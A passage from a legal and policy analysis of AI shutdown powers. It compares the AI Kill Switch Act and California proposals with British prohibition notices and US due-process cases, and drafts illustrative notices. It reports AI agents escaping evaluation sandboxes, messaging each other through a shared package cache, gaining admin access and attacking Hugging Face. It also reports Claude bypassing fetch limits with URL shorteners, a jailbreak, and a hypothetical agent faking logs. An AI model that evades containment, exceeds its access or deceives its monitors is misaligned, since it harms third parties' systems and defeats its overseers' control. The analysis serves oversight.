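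A company that objected could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The company would normally know the outcome of its request to the Secretary within a week, much faster than any British appeal. But the Secretary would be reconsidering their own order, so only the court's review would be independent.

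The AI Kill Switch Act contains no rule about how an order ends. The Secretary could write conditions into an order but would not have to, so a company whose model had been offline for a month might still not know what would satisfy the department. By contrast, a prohibition notice lasts until the firm has remedied the causes of danger that the inspector listed, and Italy's data protection authority gave OpenAI a list of conditions for restarting ChatGPT.

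### Penalties and a 30-day exception

Disobeying an emergency order would cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, $20 million is nearly 15 times what it earns from the model in a day. But for a company that earns $36.5 billion a year from a model, or $100 million a day, the maximum penalty would be a fifth of that daily revenue. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company that defied a judge's injunction would risk far more. The bill has no criminal penalty like the one that sent Kinsley Eze to prison.

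One clause could weaken the penalties further. The bill does not count a violation that results from a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a faulty report, but under an emergency order it could excuse a company whose shutdown system failed for a month, cancelling as much as $600 million in penalties. A developer that overlooked a running copy, as OpenAI did, would probably rely on the clause too.

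### What counts as loss of control

The Secretary could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" has occurred. The definition includes unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Several other kinds of covered incident need not involve harm, such as a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or hiding a capability or an action from a monitoring system. The definition also includes what the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples are a model that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its own safety restrictions without permission, subverts monitoring or gains access to its own weights.

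This definition is very wide. It arguably covers an AI agent that is asked to repair a program and instead deletes the test the program keeps failing, since the agent has pursued a goal that nobody intended. Gruetzemacher's (2026) framework for managing loss-of-control incidents uses a much narrower definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. That definition covers AI systems that operate outside anyone's control and are hard to bring back under it.

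The wide definition is probably better for a stop order. Once nobody can regain control of a model, an order to its developer is unlikely to help. The proportionality requirement would also stop the Secretary from shutting down a whole model over a deleted test. However, the definition covers so much everyday misbehaviour that companies would have little idea when to expect an order, and the bill would require them to report every such incident within 15 days.

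In another respect the trigger is narrower than that of a prohibition notice. A British inspector can act on a risk, whereas the Secretary could use the emergency power only after an incident had happened. In the sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), one supporter praises the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the bill applies similar words to the graduated measures that companies must be able to take, not to the emergency power.

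### The two incidents behind the bill

Lieu's office gave two recent events as reasons for the bill, and it is doubtful whether the bill would have covered either of them.

The bill may not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also notes that the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The department could reply that red-teaming must take place in a controlled environment, and that the agents left it when they reached the internet. That is a good argument about red-teaming, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI would say that its evaluation still qualified. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol,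 which was on sale by then. That would help the department answer the objection about release, but not the one about testing.

The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, which makes the mismatch less surprising (Virtualization Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*, 2026). Its drafters presumably wanted to let companies provoke bad behaviour in the laboratory without reporting it, which is a reasonable aim. They could keep the exclusion but have it end as soon as a model affects any system outside the test.

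The other event was the withdrawal of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Lieu's office says had such advanced hacking abilities that the Department of Commerce had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut them down. Because a dangerous ability is not a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could not have issued an order unless one of the models had hidden something or misbehaved, and the government would have needed the export law again. Section 22 of the 1974 Act, by contrast, allows a prohibition notice against a physical danger before any incident has occurred.

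### Prospects in Congress

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still with the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. If it doesn't, he will have more influence in the next session, when Democrats will have the House majority, because they have elected him to their fourth-highest post. In the Senate, John Kennedy announced a separate kill switch bill in September, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Congress had no timetable for voting on it.

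Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect California's plans. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in areas that include outside audits and incident reporting. This might leave California's shutdown order in place but block the audits meant to verify the containment protocols. A revised outline of 19 November would instead keep state laws more protective than the federal one. The bill's sponsors have not yet published the new text.

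### Proposals from companies and a ballot initiative

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in a November 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

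Microsoft followed on 8 December. Its president, Brad Smith, wants Congress to let the government test frontier models itself and halt the release of any it considers too dangerous, according to *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026). Smith wants a law in the first half of 2027.

Both men would have officials step in before customers depend on a model, when a halt would be least disruptive. The nuclear regulator has a similar power to withhold consent for restarting a reactor. Microsoft would exempt open-weight models to spare smaller developers rules they cannot meet. The exemption is generous, because a check before release matters most for these models, as nobody can recall published weights. It is easier to justify for models well behind the frontier than for those close to it.

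An earlier proposal, a ballot initiative in California, would have gone furthest towards creating an AI equivalent of HSE. It would have set up a California AI Safety Commission with seven expert members (California Legislative Analyst's Office, *A.G. File No. 2025-034*, January 2026). The commission would register frontier companies, review their safety plans and certify them every year, and conduct investigations and audits. In limited circumstances it could delay an expansion of a model's capabilities, and it could issue emergency orders to deal with imminent catastrophic harm. Fines could reach 20% of a company's revenue from California, and executives who deliberately broke the rules could face two to six years in prison. Some private individuals and organisations could also sue, giving them part of the third-party role that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

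The initiative does not appear to have become law, since the governor's office was still presenting emergency shutdown authority as new in November 2026.

### The designs compared

The table sets these designs beside the British prohibition notice. Dashes mark points that the published summaries leave out.

| Design | Who gives the order | Trigger | Steps short of shutdown | When the order binds | Who reviews it |
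|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British prohibition notice | An inspector | Risk of serious personal injury | Advice, improvement notice, ban on one activity | At once or on a set date | Employment tribunal |
| California agency's report | The state | Emergency in which the company refuses to act | Corrective orders that the company can contest first | At once for a shutdown | A court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Slowing the model, cutting off users or accounts | At once | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court |
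| California ballot initiative | AI Safety Commission | Imminent catastrophic harm | Changing or revoking a certificate, delaying new capabilities | — | — |
| Amodei's outline | US government | Risky training | Outside testing, evaluators inside companies | At the training stage | — |
| Microsoft's plan | US government | A model too dangerous to release | Government testing | Before release | — |

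A prohibition notice is the only one of these that a front-line official can clearly issue alone.

### Undefined triggers

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, makes a similar complaint about California's term "emergency". It also criticises the SAFE AI Act, outlined by three members of the House on 19 November, which would let officials stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Officials would have to judge under pressure whether either standard was met. The companies' own safety policies offer little help. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*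 found no clear thresholds for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

Section 22 also calls for judgement, since "risk of serious personal injury" is no more measurable than "serious and immediate danger". British inspectors have used the phrase for half a century and serve over a thousand prohibition notices a year, so firms, inspectors and tribunals have learned from the results what it means. Officials might use an AI shutdown power once in five years, which would leave companies with almost no past cases to learn from. The law or official guidance would therefore have to provide examples from the start.

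The AI Kill Switch Act shows that listing examples can also go wrong, because its list covers trivial misbehaviour and may not cover the attack that made the bill famous. It would be better to combine a general standard, such as a serious risk of grave harm, with a list of events that always meet it, and to let officials act on other dangers if they can give reasons. One obvious event to list would be a model breaking into another company's systems, whether or not it was being tested at the time.

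### Who gives the order

California's recommendations give the shutdown power to "the state" without naming an official. This leaves a company unsure whose order it must obey, and in an emergency agencies could lose hours working out who is in charge. A bill could easily specify who holds the power. The Office of Emergency Services, which already receives incident reports under SB 53, would be one candidate, though it would need people who can judge whether a model is dangerous.

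The AI Kill Switch Act names a very senior official, the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would have to consult two other top officials before ordering anything, even the suspension of one account. The bill has the middle levels of an enforcement pyramid, but using them takes as much effort as using the top level. The Secretary may therefore act only in a disaster, or may well prefer to shut a model down rather than slow it once the consultation is done.

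Its supporters could reply that an order to stop a product with hundreds of millions of users should come from someone accountable to the President and Congress. That argument is reasonable for a full shutdown, although involving the Secretary brings the decision closer to politics. It is much less persuasive for small corrections. Congress could let the cybersecurity agency's staff order those and leave orders that affect all of a model's users to the Secretary.

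### Emergency power without inspectors

HSE's inspectors can find dangers by visiting a site or being told by somebody there. The AI Kill Switch Act would not create a similar routine. The department could issue subpoenas and investigate, but its only explicit power to inspect sites is to check that a company has obeyed an order. It would usually learn of an incident from the company, up to 15 days after the company learned of it.

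OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, 22 days after the attack ended. California's agency wants to cut the state's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, which would have made the report due on 22 July. Neither deadline would have stopped the attack, which was already over. Had OpenAI understood the alert of 27 June, a 48-hour deadline would have brought officials in by 29 June, twelve days before the break-in began. But its staff thought there was nothing to stop, so they would not have reported an incident.

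An emergency power created before there are inspectors would probably go unused, because an official who hears about dangers late and has never visited the company will find it hard to justify an order that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Ayres and Braithwaite gave the example of a television regulator whose one great power everyone knew it would not use. The argument for creating the power first and adding inspectors later is that a short bill is easier to pass, and that without the power even well-informed officials could only ask a company to stop. Lieu has called his bill a "common sense idea" that Congress could approve in its last weeks.

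California's proposals come closer to solving this, because auditors would examine models throughout training and deployment, and the agency wants to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. An auditor who saw agents passing messages to one another in May could have asked why. But auditors could not issue orders, so the state would still need its own staff to receive their warnings and act the same day. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that the commission in the ballot initiative would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which the companies would have paid through fees. If the cost were $50 million a year, a developer whose model brings in $10 million a day would earn that amount in five days.

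## Stopping first and hearing the case later

The US Constitution forbids the government to take property without "due process of law", which courts normally read as a right to some kind of hearing before the government takes anything valuable. Parliament faced no such rule when it let British inspectors halt work first and leave disputes to a tribunal. The American proposals for immediate shutdown orders all depend on an exception to the rule. An American official could probably halt a deployment before any hearing, but only under a carefully written statute.

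### When the hearing can come afterwards

The general test comes from a case about disability benefits. George Eldridge had received them since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it had tentatively decided that he was no longer disabled. He disagreed by letter, his payments stopped, and he sued because nobody had given him a hearing first. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled against him and told courts to weigh three things:

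- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost largely because a mistake was unlikely and the agency could correct it. These decisions mostly rested on routine medical reports, and anyone who won a later appeal would receive the missing payments. According to a summary on the legal reference site FindLaw, the Court contrasted him with people on welfare, who are entitled to a hearing before their payments stop because they may have nothing else to live on.

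A halt is unlikely to leave a frontier developer destitute, but the developer would have a better argument than Eldridge on both of the points that decided his case. Nobody would repay the revenue it lost during a mistaken halt, and tests for dangerous abilities are much less settled than medical examinations. The government would answer that delaying a halt to hold a hearing first could allow a disaster.

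Courts have a more specific rule for urgent dangers, which goes back to *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908). In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold store to destroy them, because they said the poultry had gone bad. When the company refused, the officials shut down its whole business, with about $2 million of goods in storage. The company argued that there was no emergency, because the poultry would keep for three months. The Supreme Court held that the city did not have to hold a hearing before destroying the poultry. It reasoned that somebody would have had to guard the barrels in the meantime, and that it was largely for legislators to decide whether bad food was too dangerous to leave until after a hearing.

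The food's owner could still sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to convince a jury that the food had been bad. That protection is weaker today because later rules on official immunity shield most officials who make reasonable mistakes. The Court also thought closing the entire business seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", although the company had not asked for a ruling on that. An order to suspend one dangerous model would therefore be easier to defend than an order to shut down everything the developer runs.

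The closest precedent for an AI stop order comes from coal mining. In 1972 a dam made of mine waste collapsed at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless. To prevent similar disasters, Congress passed a surface mining law in 1977 that contains American versions of both British notices. Under the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger to the public must order the mine, or the relevant part of it, to stop at once. For a lesser breach, the inspector sets a deadline of up to 90 days and must stop the work if the operator misses it. Anyone whose information led to the inspection may accompany the inspector.

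Mining companies challenged the immediate orders and won at first. The trial judge found that inspectors had issued three such orders against one company, which lost a lot of money before it got them overturned on appeal. He banned further orders until Congress made the criteria less subjective. He also wanted the Secretary of the Interior to answer requests for temporary relief within 24 hours instead of the five days the law allowed.

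The Supreme Court reversed him in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Assn., Inc.* (1981), finding the criteria specific enough. For example, a danger of death or serious injury counts if a rational person would not expose themselves to it for as long as the repair would take. That leaves much to the inspector's judgement, but the Court had already upheld vaguer tests, such as "dangerous to health". A mine operator could also get a quick decision on temporary relief, then a full hearing and review by a judge. The Court took the three overturned orders as a sign that the appeals worked, but said a pattern of abuse might lead to a different result.

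The mining law protects operators in two other ways. An order to stop mining expires after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the site, and an inspector can withdraw it at any time, which a British inspector cannot do with an immediate notice. Courts have taken the deadlines seriously. In *Mullins Coal Co. v. Clark* (1985), the Secretary had missed the five-day limit, and a federal court in Virginia held that further appeals within the department would be futile for the company.

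An AI stop order could meet the standard in *Hodel*, but the bills would need changes. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same five-day limit as the mining law, but no expiry date, and its definition of loss of control covers trivial misbehaviour. Evidence would be a harder problem, because an inspector can photograph a dam that is about to fail, while the evidence against a model might be test results that the developer's own scientists interpret differently. No court seems to have decided whether such results justify skipping a hearing.

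The exception covers only emergencies. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in a brief to the Supreme Court that the Environmental Protection Agency was violating due process by issuing orders on its own authority. It said that the orders left recipients no real choice but to comply, and that there was no good reason to postpone review, especially when nothing was urgent. The Court did not rule on due process, but it allowed the landowners in the case to challenge their order immediately. California's plan to let companies contest ordinary corrective orders before they become binding would largely avoid this objection.

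### Whether a stop order restricts speech

The Supreme Court has allowed the hearing to come later "where only property rights are concerned". A developer could argue that more than property is at stake when an official switches off a chatbot that answers millions of questions about politics, religion and medicine. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, orders that forbid speech in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would damage national security.

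In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) gives two reasons for treating a model's output as protected speech. The first is that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, even from a machine that has no rights of its own. The second is that developers make expressive choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and design its safeguards. Barthold compares these choices to the editorial control that the Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media platforms choose what to show.

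The opposing argument is that speech requires a speaker who means to communicate something. On this view, a model has no such intention and its developer does not know what it will tell a particular user, so its output is not speech and no one has a right to hear it. This is more convincing against the developer's claim than against the user's, because someone who asks a chatbot to explain a new tax law before an election is using it much as they would use a newspaper.

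Courts have not decided whether a model's output is speech. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, reports that the first court to face the question was "not prepared" to hold that it is, and that the case then settled. Lyons thinks many outputs are protected. A federal appeals court is reviewing a Minnesota law against AI tools that create fake nude images. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, expects that case to clarify what state of mind makes an AI company liable, which is a different question from whether an official can shut a model down.

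Weights are harder to describe as speech, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, examine whether they count as protected expression. Appeal courts have treated ordinary computer code as speech, but in 2001 one of them upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because of what the program did when someone ran it. A judge could take the same view of weights. This matters most for open weights, because an order is only useful if it comes before publication, and courts are most hostile to such prior restraints.

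A stop order could be lawful even if a model's outputs are speech. In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (2026), Lyons argues that this depends on a rule's purpose and how enforcing it would affect speech. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that the First Amendment did not prevent officials from closing a bookshop where prostitution was taking place, even though the closure would also stop the sale of books. An order to halt a model that is breaking into other companies' computers is similar, because the reason for the order is unrelated to the content of the model's outputs.

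The government would find it harder to defend an order that halted a model for explaining how to make a virus more contagious, because such an order restricts content. An article in Lawfare, an online legal magazine, argues that rules aimed at language models should face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it had a compelling aim and chose the least restrictive way to achieve it. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling aim, so the dispute would be over whether officials could have blocked one subject instead of the whole model.

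When Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a censorship board, the Supreme Court held in 1965 that the board had to go to court promptly and prove its case there, and could delay a film only briefly in the meantime. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would have to go to court instead. If AI outputs were held to be speech, a court would be much more likely to uphold a statute that made the official seek a judge's approval within a few days.

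A developer would also have to go to court quickly. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticises a ruling against Elon Musk in which a judge found that a loss of free speech rights was not irreparable because the plaintiff had taken almost three months to sue.

The free speech objection would have been weak in July 2026, because stopping OpenAI's agents would not have prevented anyone from saying or reading anything.

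### Political misuse

Officials could also misuse a stop power to punish a company they dislike. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that lawmakers have moved quickly to restrain AI companies but have set few clear limits on the government's power to sanction them. Huxiu's *AI Kill Switch 法案* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the "AI Kill Switch bill", warns that a government could use the switch to favour some businesses, control information or pressure other countries. It also warns that a company in sole charge of the switch might delay for commercial reasons.

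Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over procurement in early 2026 makes these fears easier to understand. On 30 March, Governor Newsom ordered California officials to review federal decisions that designate companies as supply chain risks, and to help state agencies keep buying from a company if they found its designation improper. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), many people saw the order as a response to the dispute.

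Anthropic lost government customers, but it also faced the much more serious consequence of having to switch off models when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June under the export-control directive. Masnick (2026) writes in *ai ban* that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government.

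The government may have had a good reason, since a jailbreak is serious in a model that is very good at hacking. But it never published its directive, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have treated a company on better terms with the Pentagon the same way. Masnick also points out that some investors who had accused the Biden administration of wanting to shut down powerful models cheered when Trump did it. Opinions about this power seem to depend on who holds it, so legislators would do well to agree on its limits before they know who will use it next.

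A statute could set those limits by listing the grounds for an order and ruling out others, such as a model's political opinions or a company's refusal to sell to the government. It could also require the official to publish reasons, with dangerous technical details going only to a judge. A fast appeal and an expiry date would limit the damage from a bad order. None of this would stop an official who was willing to exaggerate a danger for a few days, which could matter a great deal just before an election or a major product launch.

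Giving the power to independent officials would address that more directly. This is difficult in Washington because the Supreme Court has recently expanded the President's power to dismiss agency heads. It might be more realistic to require a career technical official to certify the danger before an order takes effect. British notices have some protection because they are so routine that an inspector has little to gain personally from any one of them.

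An official with no grudge might still halt a safe model because voters were frightened. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development.

These are good reasons to limit the power but weaker reasons to have no statute. The government halted Anthropic's models without such a statute, and Congress has exempted most decisions about export controls from the ordinary rules on judicial review. If Congress does nothing, officials can do this again, and companies will have fewer rights than they would under the AI Kill Switch Act.

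### What a mistaken halt would cost

How quickly an appeal needs to happen depends on what a halt costs and what it might prevent. The following figures are invented. Suppose that a halt costs a developer $10 million a day and that a review takes 10 days, so the halt costs $100 million. If it might prevent a disaster that would cause $20 billion of harm, stopping is worthwhile when

p > (c × t) / H = ($10 million × 10) / $20 billion = 0.5%

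where p is the probability that the halt prevents the disaster, c is the cost per day, t is the number of days and H is the harm. The threshold rises in proportion to the length of the review:

| Length of review | Cost of the halt | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $10 million | 0.05% |
| 5 days | $50 million | 0.25% |
| 10 days | $100 million | 0.5% |
| 30 days | $300 million | 1.5% |
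| 100 days | $1 billion | 5% |
| 400 days | $4 billion | 20% |

The last row is about the time between the notice to MWH and the tribunal's decision. The table makes slow reviews look slightly worse than they are, because a longer halt also covers more days on which the disaster could have happened.

The threshold also rises with other people's losses. If hospitals, banks and other users lost another $40 million a day, a ten-day halt would cost $500 million and the threshold would be 2.5%. For an order that disabled a single capability, at a cost of $1 million a day, the threshold would be only 0.05%. As with a preliminary injunction, a narrow order requires much weaker evidence than a full shutdown.

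Halting a dangerous model may do little good. Huxiu notes that shutting down a model does not recall the commands it has already sent to other systems, and a rival may offer a model with the same abilities. If the chance of a disaster is 1% but a halt would prevent only 40% of such disasters, then p, the chance that the halt prevents a disaster, is 0.4%, and a ten-day halt would not be worth its cost.

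A threshold of 0.5% would produce many false alarms. If officials halted a model every time p was exactly 0.5%, about 199 in 200 halts would prevent nothing, and those 199 would cost $19.9 billion. That might be worth paying to avoid one $20 billion disaster, but officials would probably lose the power to halt models long before they prevented one, and companies would describe the record as the pattern of abuse that the Supreme Court mentioned in *Hodel*. Even so, the mining law's test does not rule out acting on small probabilities, since a rational person would leave a mine that had a 1 in 200 chance of killing them that day.

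In practice nobody knows p. Engineers have seen many dams fail and can estimate the risk from a particular crack, but no AI model has yet caused a $20 billion disaster. One competent expert might put the probability at 0.1% and another at 1%. Those estimates fall on opposite sides of the 0.5% threshold, and there may be no evidence to show which is right. An official who wanted to act would rely on the higher estimate and the company on the lower one.

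A faster review makes this disagreement less important. If a judge could hear the case within a day, the threshold would be 0.05%, and both experts' estimates would justify a halt. A one-day hearing could establish whether the official had any real evidence, though not whether the model was safe.

Stopping first is also easier to justify when the halt is easy to reverse. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) ask how American law would treat a shutdown if AI systems had legal rights. They find that suspending a system while preserving its weights would be much easier to justify than permanently deleting it. The same is true when only the developer's property is at stake. A developer could put a suspended model back online soon after winning its appeal, whereas the cold store in Chicago could never have got its poultry back.

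## What a notice to a frontier developer would have to do

An official would first have to decide how much to stop, because a halt is easier to justify when it is narrow and easy to reverse. Switching a model off for everyone would be the wrong choice for most faults.

### What an official can halt

The table lists seven things an official could order a developer to stop, roughly from narrowest to broadest. The times are estimates that assume the developer wants to comply.

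| What stops | Who can stop it | How fast | What else stops | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One capability or tool | The developer | Hours to days | Harmless uses of the same feature | Yes |
| Some accounts | The developer, or a cloud company that sells access to the model | Minutes, once somebody has found them | The work of any innocent customer on the list | Yes |
| Agents' internet access | Whoever runs the computers the agents use | Minutes to hours | Tasks and tests that need live websites | Yes |
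| One version of a model | The developer and the cloud companies | About a day | Products that rely on the newer version | Yes, if the developer has kept the older one |
| All outside access | The developer and the cloud companies | Hours to a day | Every service that depends on the model | Yes, but customers may have left |
| Use inside the company | The developer | Days, if copies are hard to find | The company's own research and programming | Yes |
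| A training run | The developer or the data centre's operator | Minutes to hours | Little outside the company | Yes, from the last saved copy |

Developers have done most of these things without an order. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people after it produced images such as racially diverse Nazi soldiers. The rest of Gemini kept working, and Google took six months to bring the feature back. A block like this is less reliable against a dangerous ability, because the model still has the ability and a jailbreak may bring it out.

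A developer can cut off an account in minutes but needs longer to find the right accounts. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. The company spent ten days tracing the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

The best-documented case of a developer withdrawing a model version is OpenAI's reversal of an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update, released on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users and agree with bad ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April, which reduced the problem, and began restoring the previous version the next day. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep ChatGPT stable. A regulator ordering an immediate withdrawal would have to allow about a day for it or accept that the service might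 go down.

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October 2026, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action, including submitting a sensitive form and accessing data behind a website's paywall. The suspension did not affect customers, and researchers can still test agents on saved copies of websites, though the results will be less realistic. Suspending internet access would also have been the right level of intervention for OpenAI in July 2026, since the agents could not have attacked Hugging Face without it.

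The main cost of halting a training run is leaving the chips idle. At $2 an hour per chip, idling 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day. A model could hurt someone before its training ends, because agents already act during training. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May.

### Finding the person in control

A prohibition notice binds only the person who controls the activity, and with AI that person is not always the developer. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has the technical control needed to carry out a shutdown. This may be a network company that can block one internet address or many, or a data centre that can disconnect a single chip or the whole building.

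*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary case in which a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking work, and runs it on leased space in a data centre. The agent starts breaking into hospitals and utilities, and feeds the firm false logs. A notice to the model's developer would achieve nothing, because the developer has no control over the adapted agent. The firm could stop the agent but thinks nothing is wrong, so an inspector would do best to serve notices on both the firm and the data centre's operator.

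Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, thinks shutting down an AI system is technically easy when officials know where it is running. "You literally unplug a cable," he told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?* Colgan and colleagues are more pessimistic because they ask who has the legal right to do it. They conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut a data centre's power quickly, and that backup power might keep the centre running anyway, as it did in two recent events. They think the realistic route, if companies will not act voluntarily, is through the courts.

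A prohibition notice would avoid much of this difficulty, because the operator can switch off the backup power as well as the mains, and the inspector does not need a judge. Vermeer says that companies have little reason to use a kill switch even if they have one, since they lose money and customers in a shutdown. Disobeying a notice is a crime, so a notice would give them a reason. But no order to one operator would work against an agent that could move to other computers faster than officials could find it.

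### An improvement notice on isolating evaluations

The two illustrative notices below assume that a law like the 1974 Act applied to OpenAI in July 2026 and covered damage to computer systems as well as injury. They also assume that an inspector with access to the company's logs arrived on 6 July, after agents had knocked out the internal software service and before OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations.

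That service was a package repository, a store from which agents could install programs. Wijk and colleagues explain that it did not separate its users' activity. Agents with permission to install packages could also create folders in the repository's cache, and they used these folders to send one another messages. According to OpenAI, a model first gained administrator access to the repository on 26 June.

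> *Illustration: improvement notice*
>
> To OpenAI, 6 July 2026
>
> In the inspector's opinion, OpenAI is breaking its duty to keep the risk that its work poses to others as low as is reasonably practicable.
>
> The reason is that OpenAI runs AI agents without their usual safeguards and has them attack software in sandboxes that share a package repository. Agents can use the repository to exchange messages and to reach the internet. A model gained administrator access to the repository on 26 June.
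>
> OpenAI must remedy this breach by 7 August 2026, by following the schedule or taking other equally effective measures.
>
> Schedule
>
> 1. Give each sandbox its own read-only copy of the packages that its task requires.
> 2. Remove every connection between sandboxes and every connection from a sandbox to any other network.
> 3. Have people who did not build the sandboxes try to send data out of a sandbox and between sandboxes. Close any route they find, and repeat the test until they find none.

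Most of this notice is easy to write because the inspector can see that the sandboxes share a repository, OpenAI can finish each step, and someone else can check the result. The words "equally effective" should not cause the trouble they did for BT Fleet, because OpenAI could reasonably take every step in the schedule.

Each notice should deal with one requirement, so this one leaves out how OpenAI handled the alert of 27 June. The inspector would serve a second notice about the procedure for pausing an evaluation.

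### A prohibition notice on agents with network access

The improvement notice gives OpenAI 32 days, and the attack on Hugging Face began after five days. The inspector would therefore need to stop the evaluations from restarting in the meantime.

An illustrative prohibition notice to OpenAI, dated 6 July 2026 and taking immediate effect, could read: "In the inspector's opinion, OpenAI is likely to resume cyber evaluations that risk serious damage to other people's computer systems. The risk arises because agents without their usual safeguards have reached the internet through the package repository, and OpenAI has no test showing that its repair closed this route. OpenAI must not run agents without those safeguards in cyber evaluations until it has closed every route by which they could exchange data with computers outside their sandboxes, and has tested that the routes are closed."

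Under this notice, OpenAI would have had to test its patch before resuming on 7 July. The second cause also makes the notice easier to defend. If later tests showed that the patch had worked, a tribunal following *Chevron* might reject the first cause, but OpenAI would still have lacked a test on 6 July.

The inspector should not list the missing safeguards as a separate cause, because restoring them would have defeated the purpose of the evaluation. As drafted, the notice lets OpenAI run the same test in sealed sandboxes and does not affect ChatGPT.

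### Clauses that are hard to write

Neither notice names a model. Two models took part in the attack, and if a notice named only those two, the company could carry on with a third. If it covered "any model of similar ability", the company would have to guess which models that included. Describing the activity is easier, but the description can be too narrow or too broad. A ban on running agents in cyber evaluations would not cover agents in training, while a ban on running any agent that can use a command line would stop the company's programmers from using their coding tools.

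Exceptions for network access are another problem, because some tests need the internet. An agent that can request any web address can put information into the address itself, so an inspector who allowed agents only to read web pages would still leave them a way to send data out. Claude has used URL-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching pages.

A notice may also need to bind companies other than the developer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into real systems during tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. A notice to Anthropic could have stopped its own use of these tests, but an inspector would have had to serve a notice on the partner to protect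 the partner's other clients.

The hardest clause to write would concern the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An inspector can order a company to fix its security by a certain date, but it is not obvious when a company would have complied with an order to make a model less willing to do harm, and nobody yet knows a reliable way to do that.

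### Published weights

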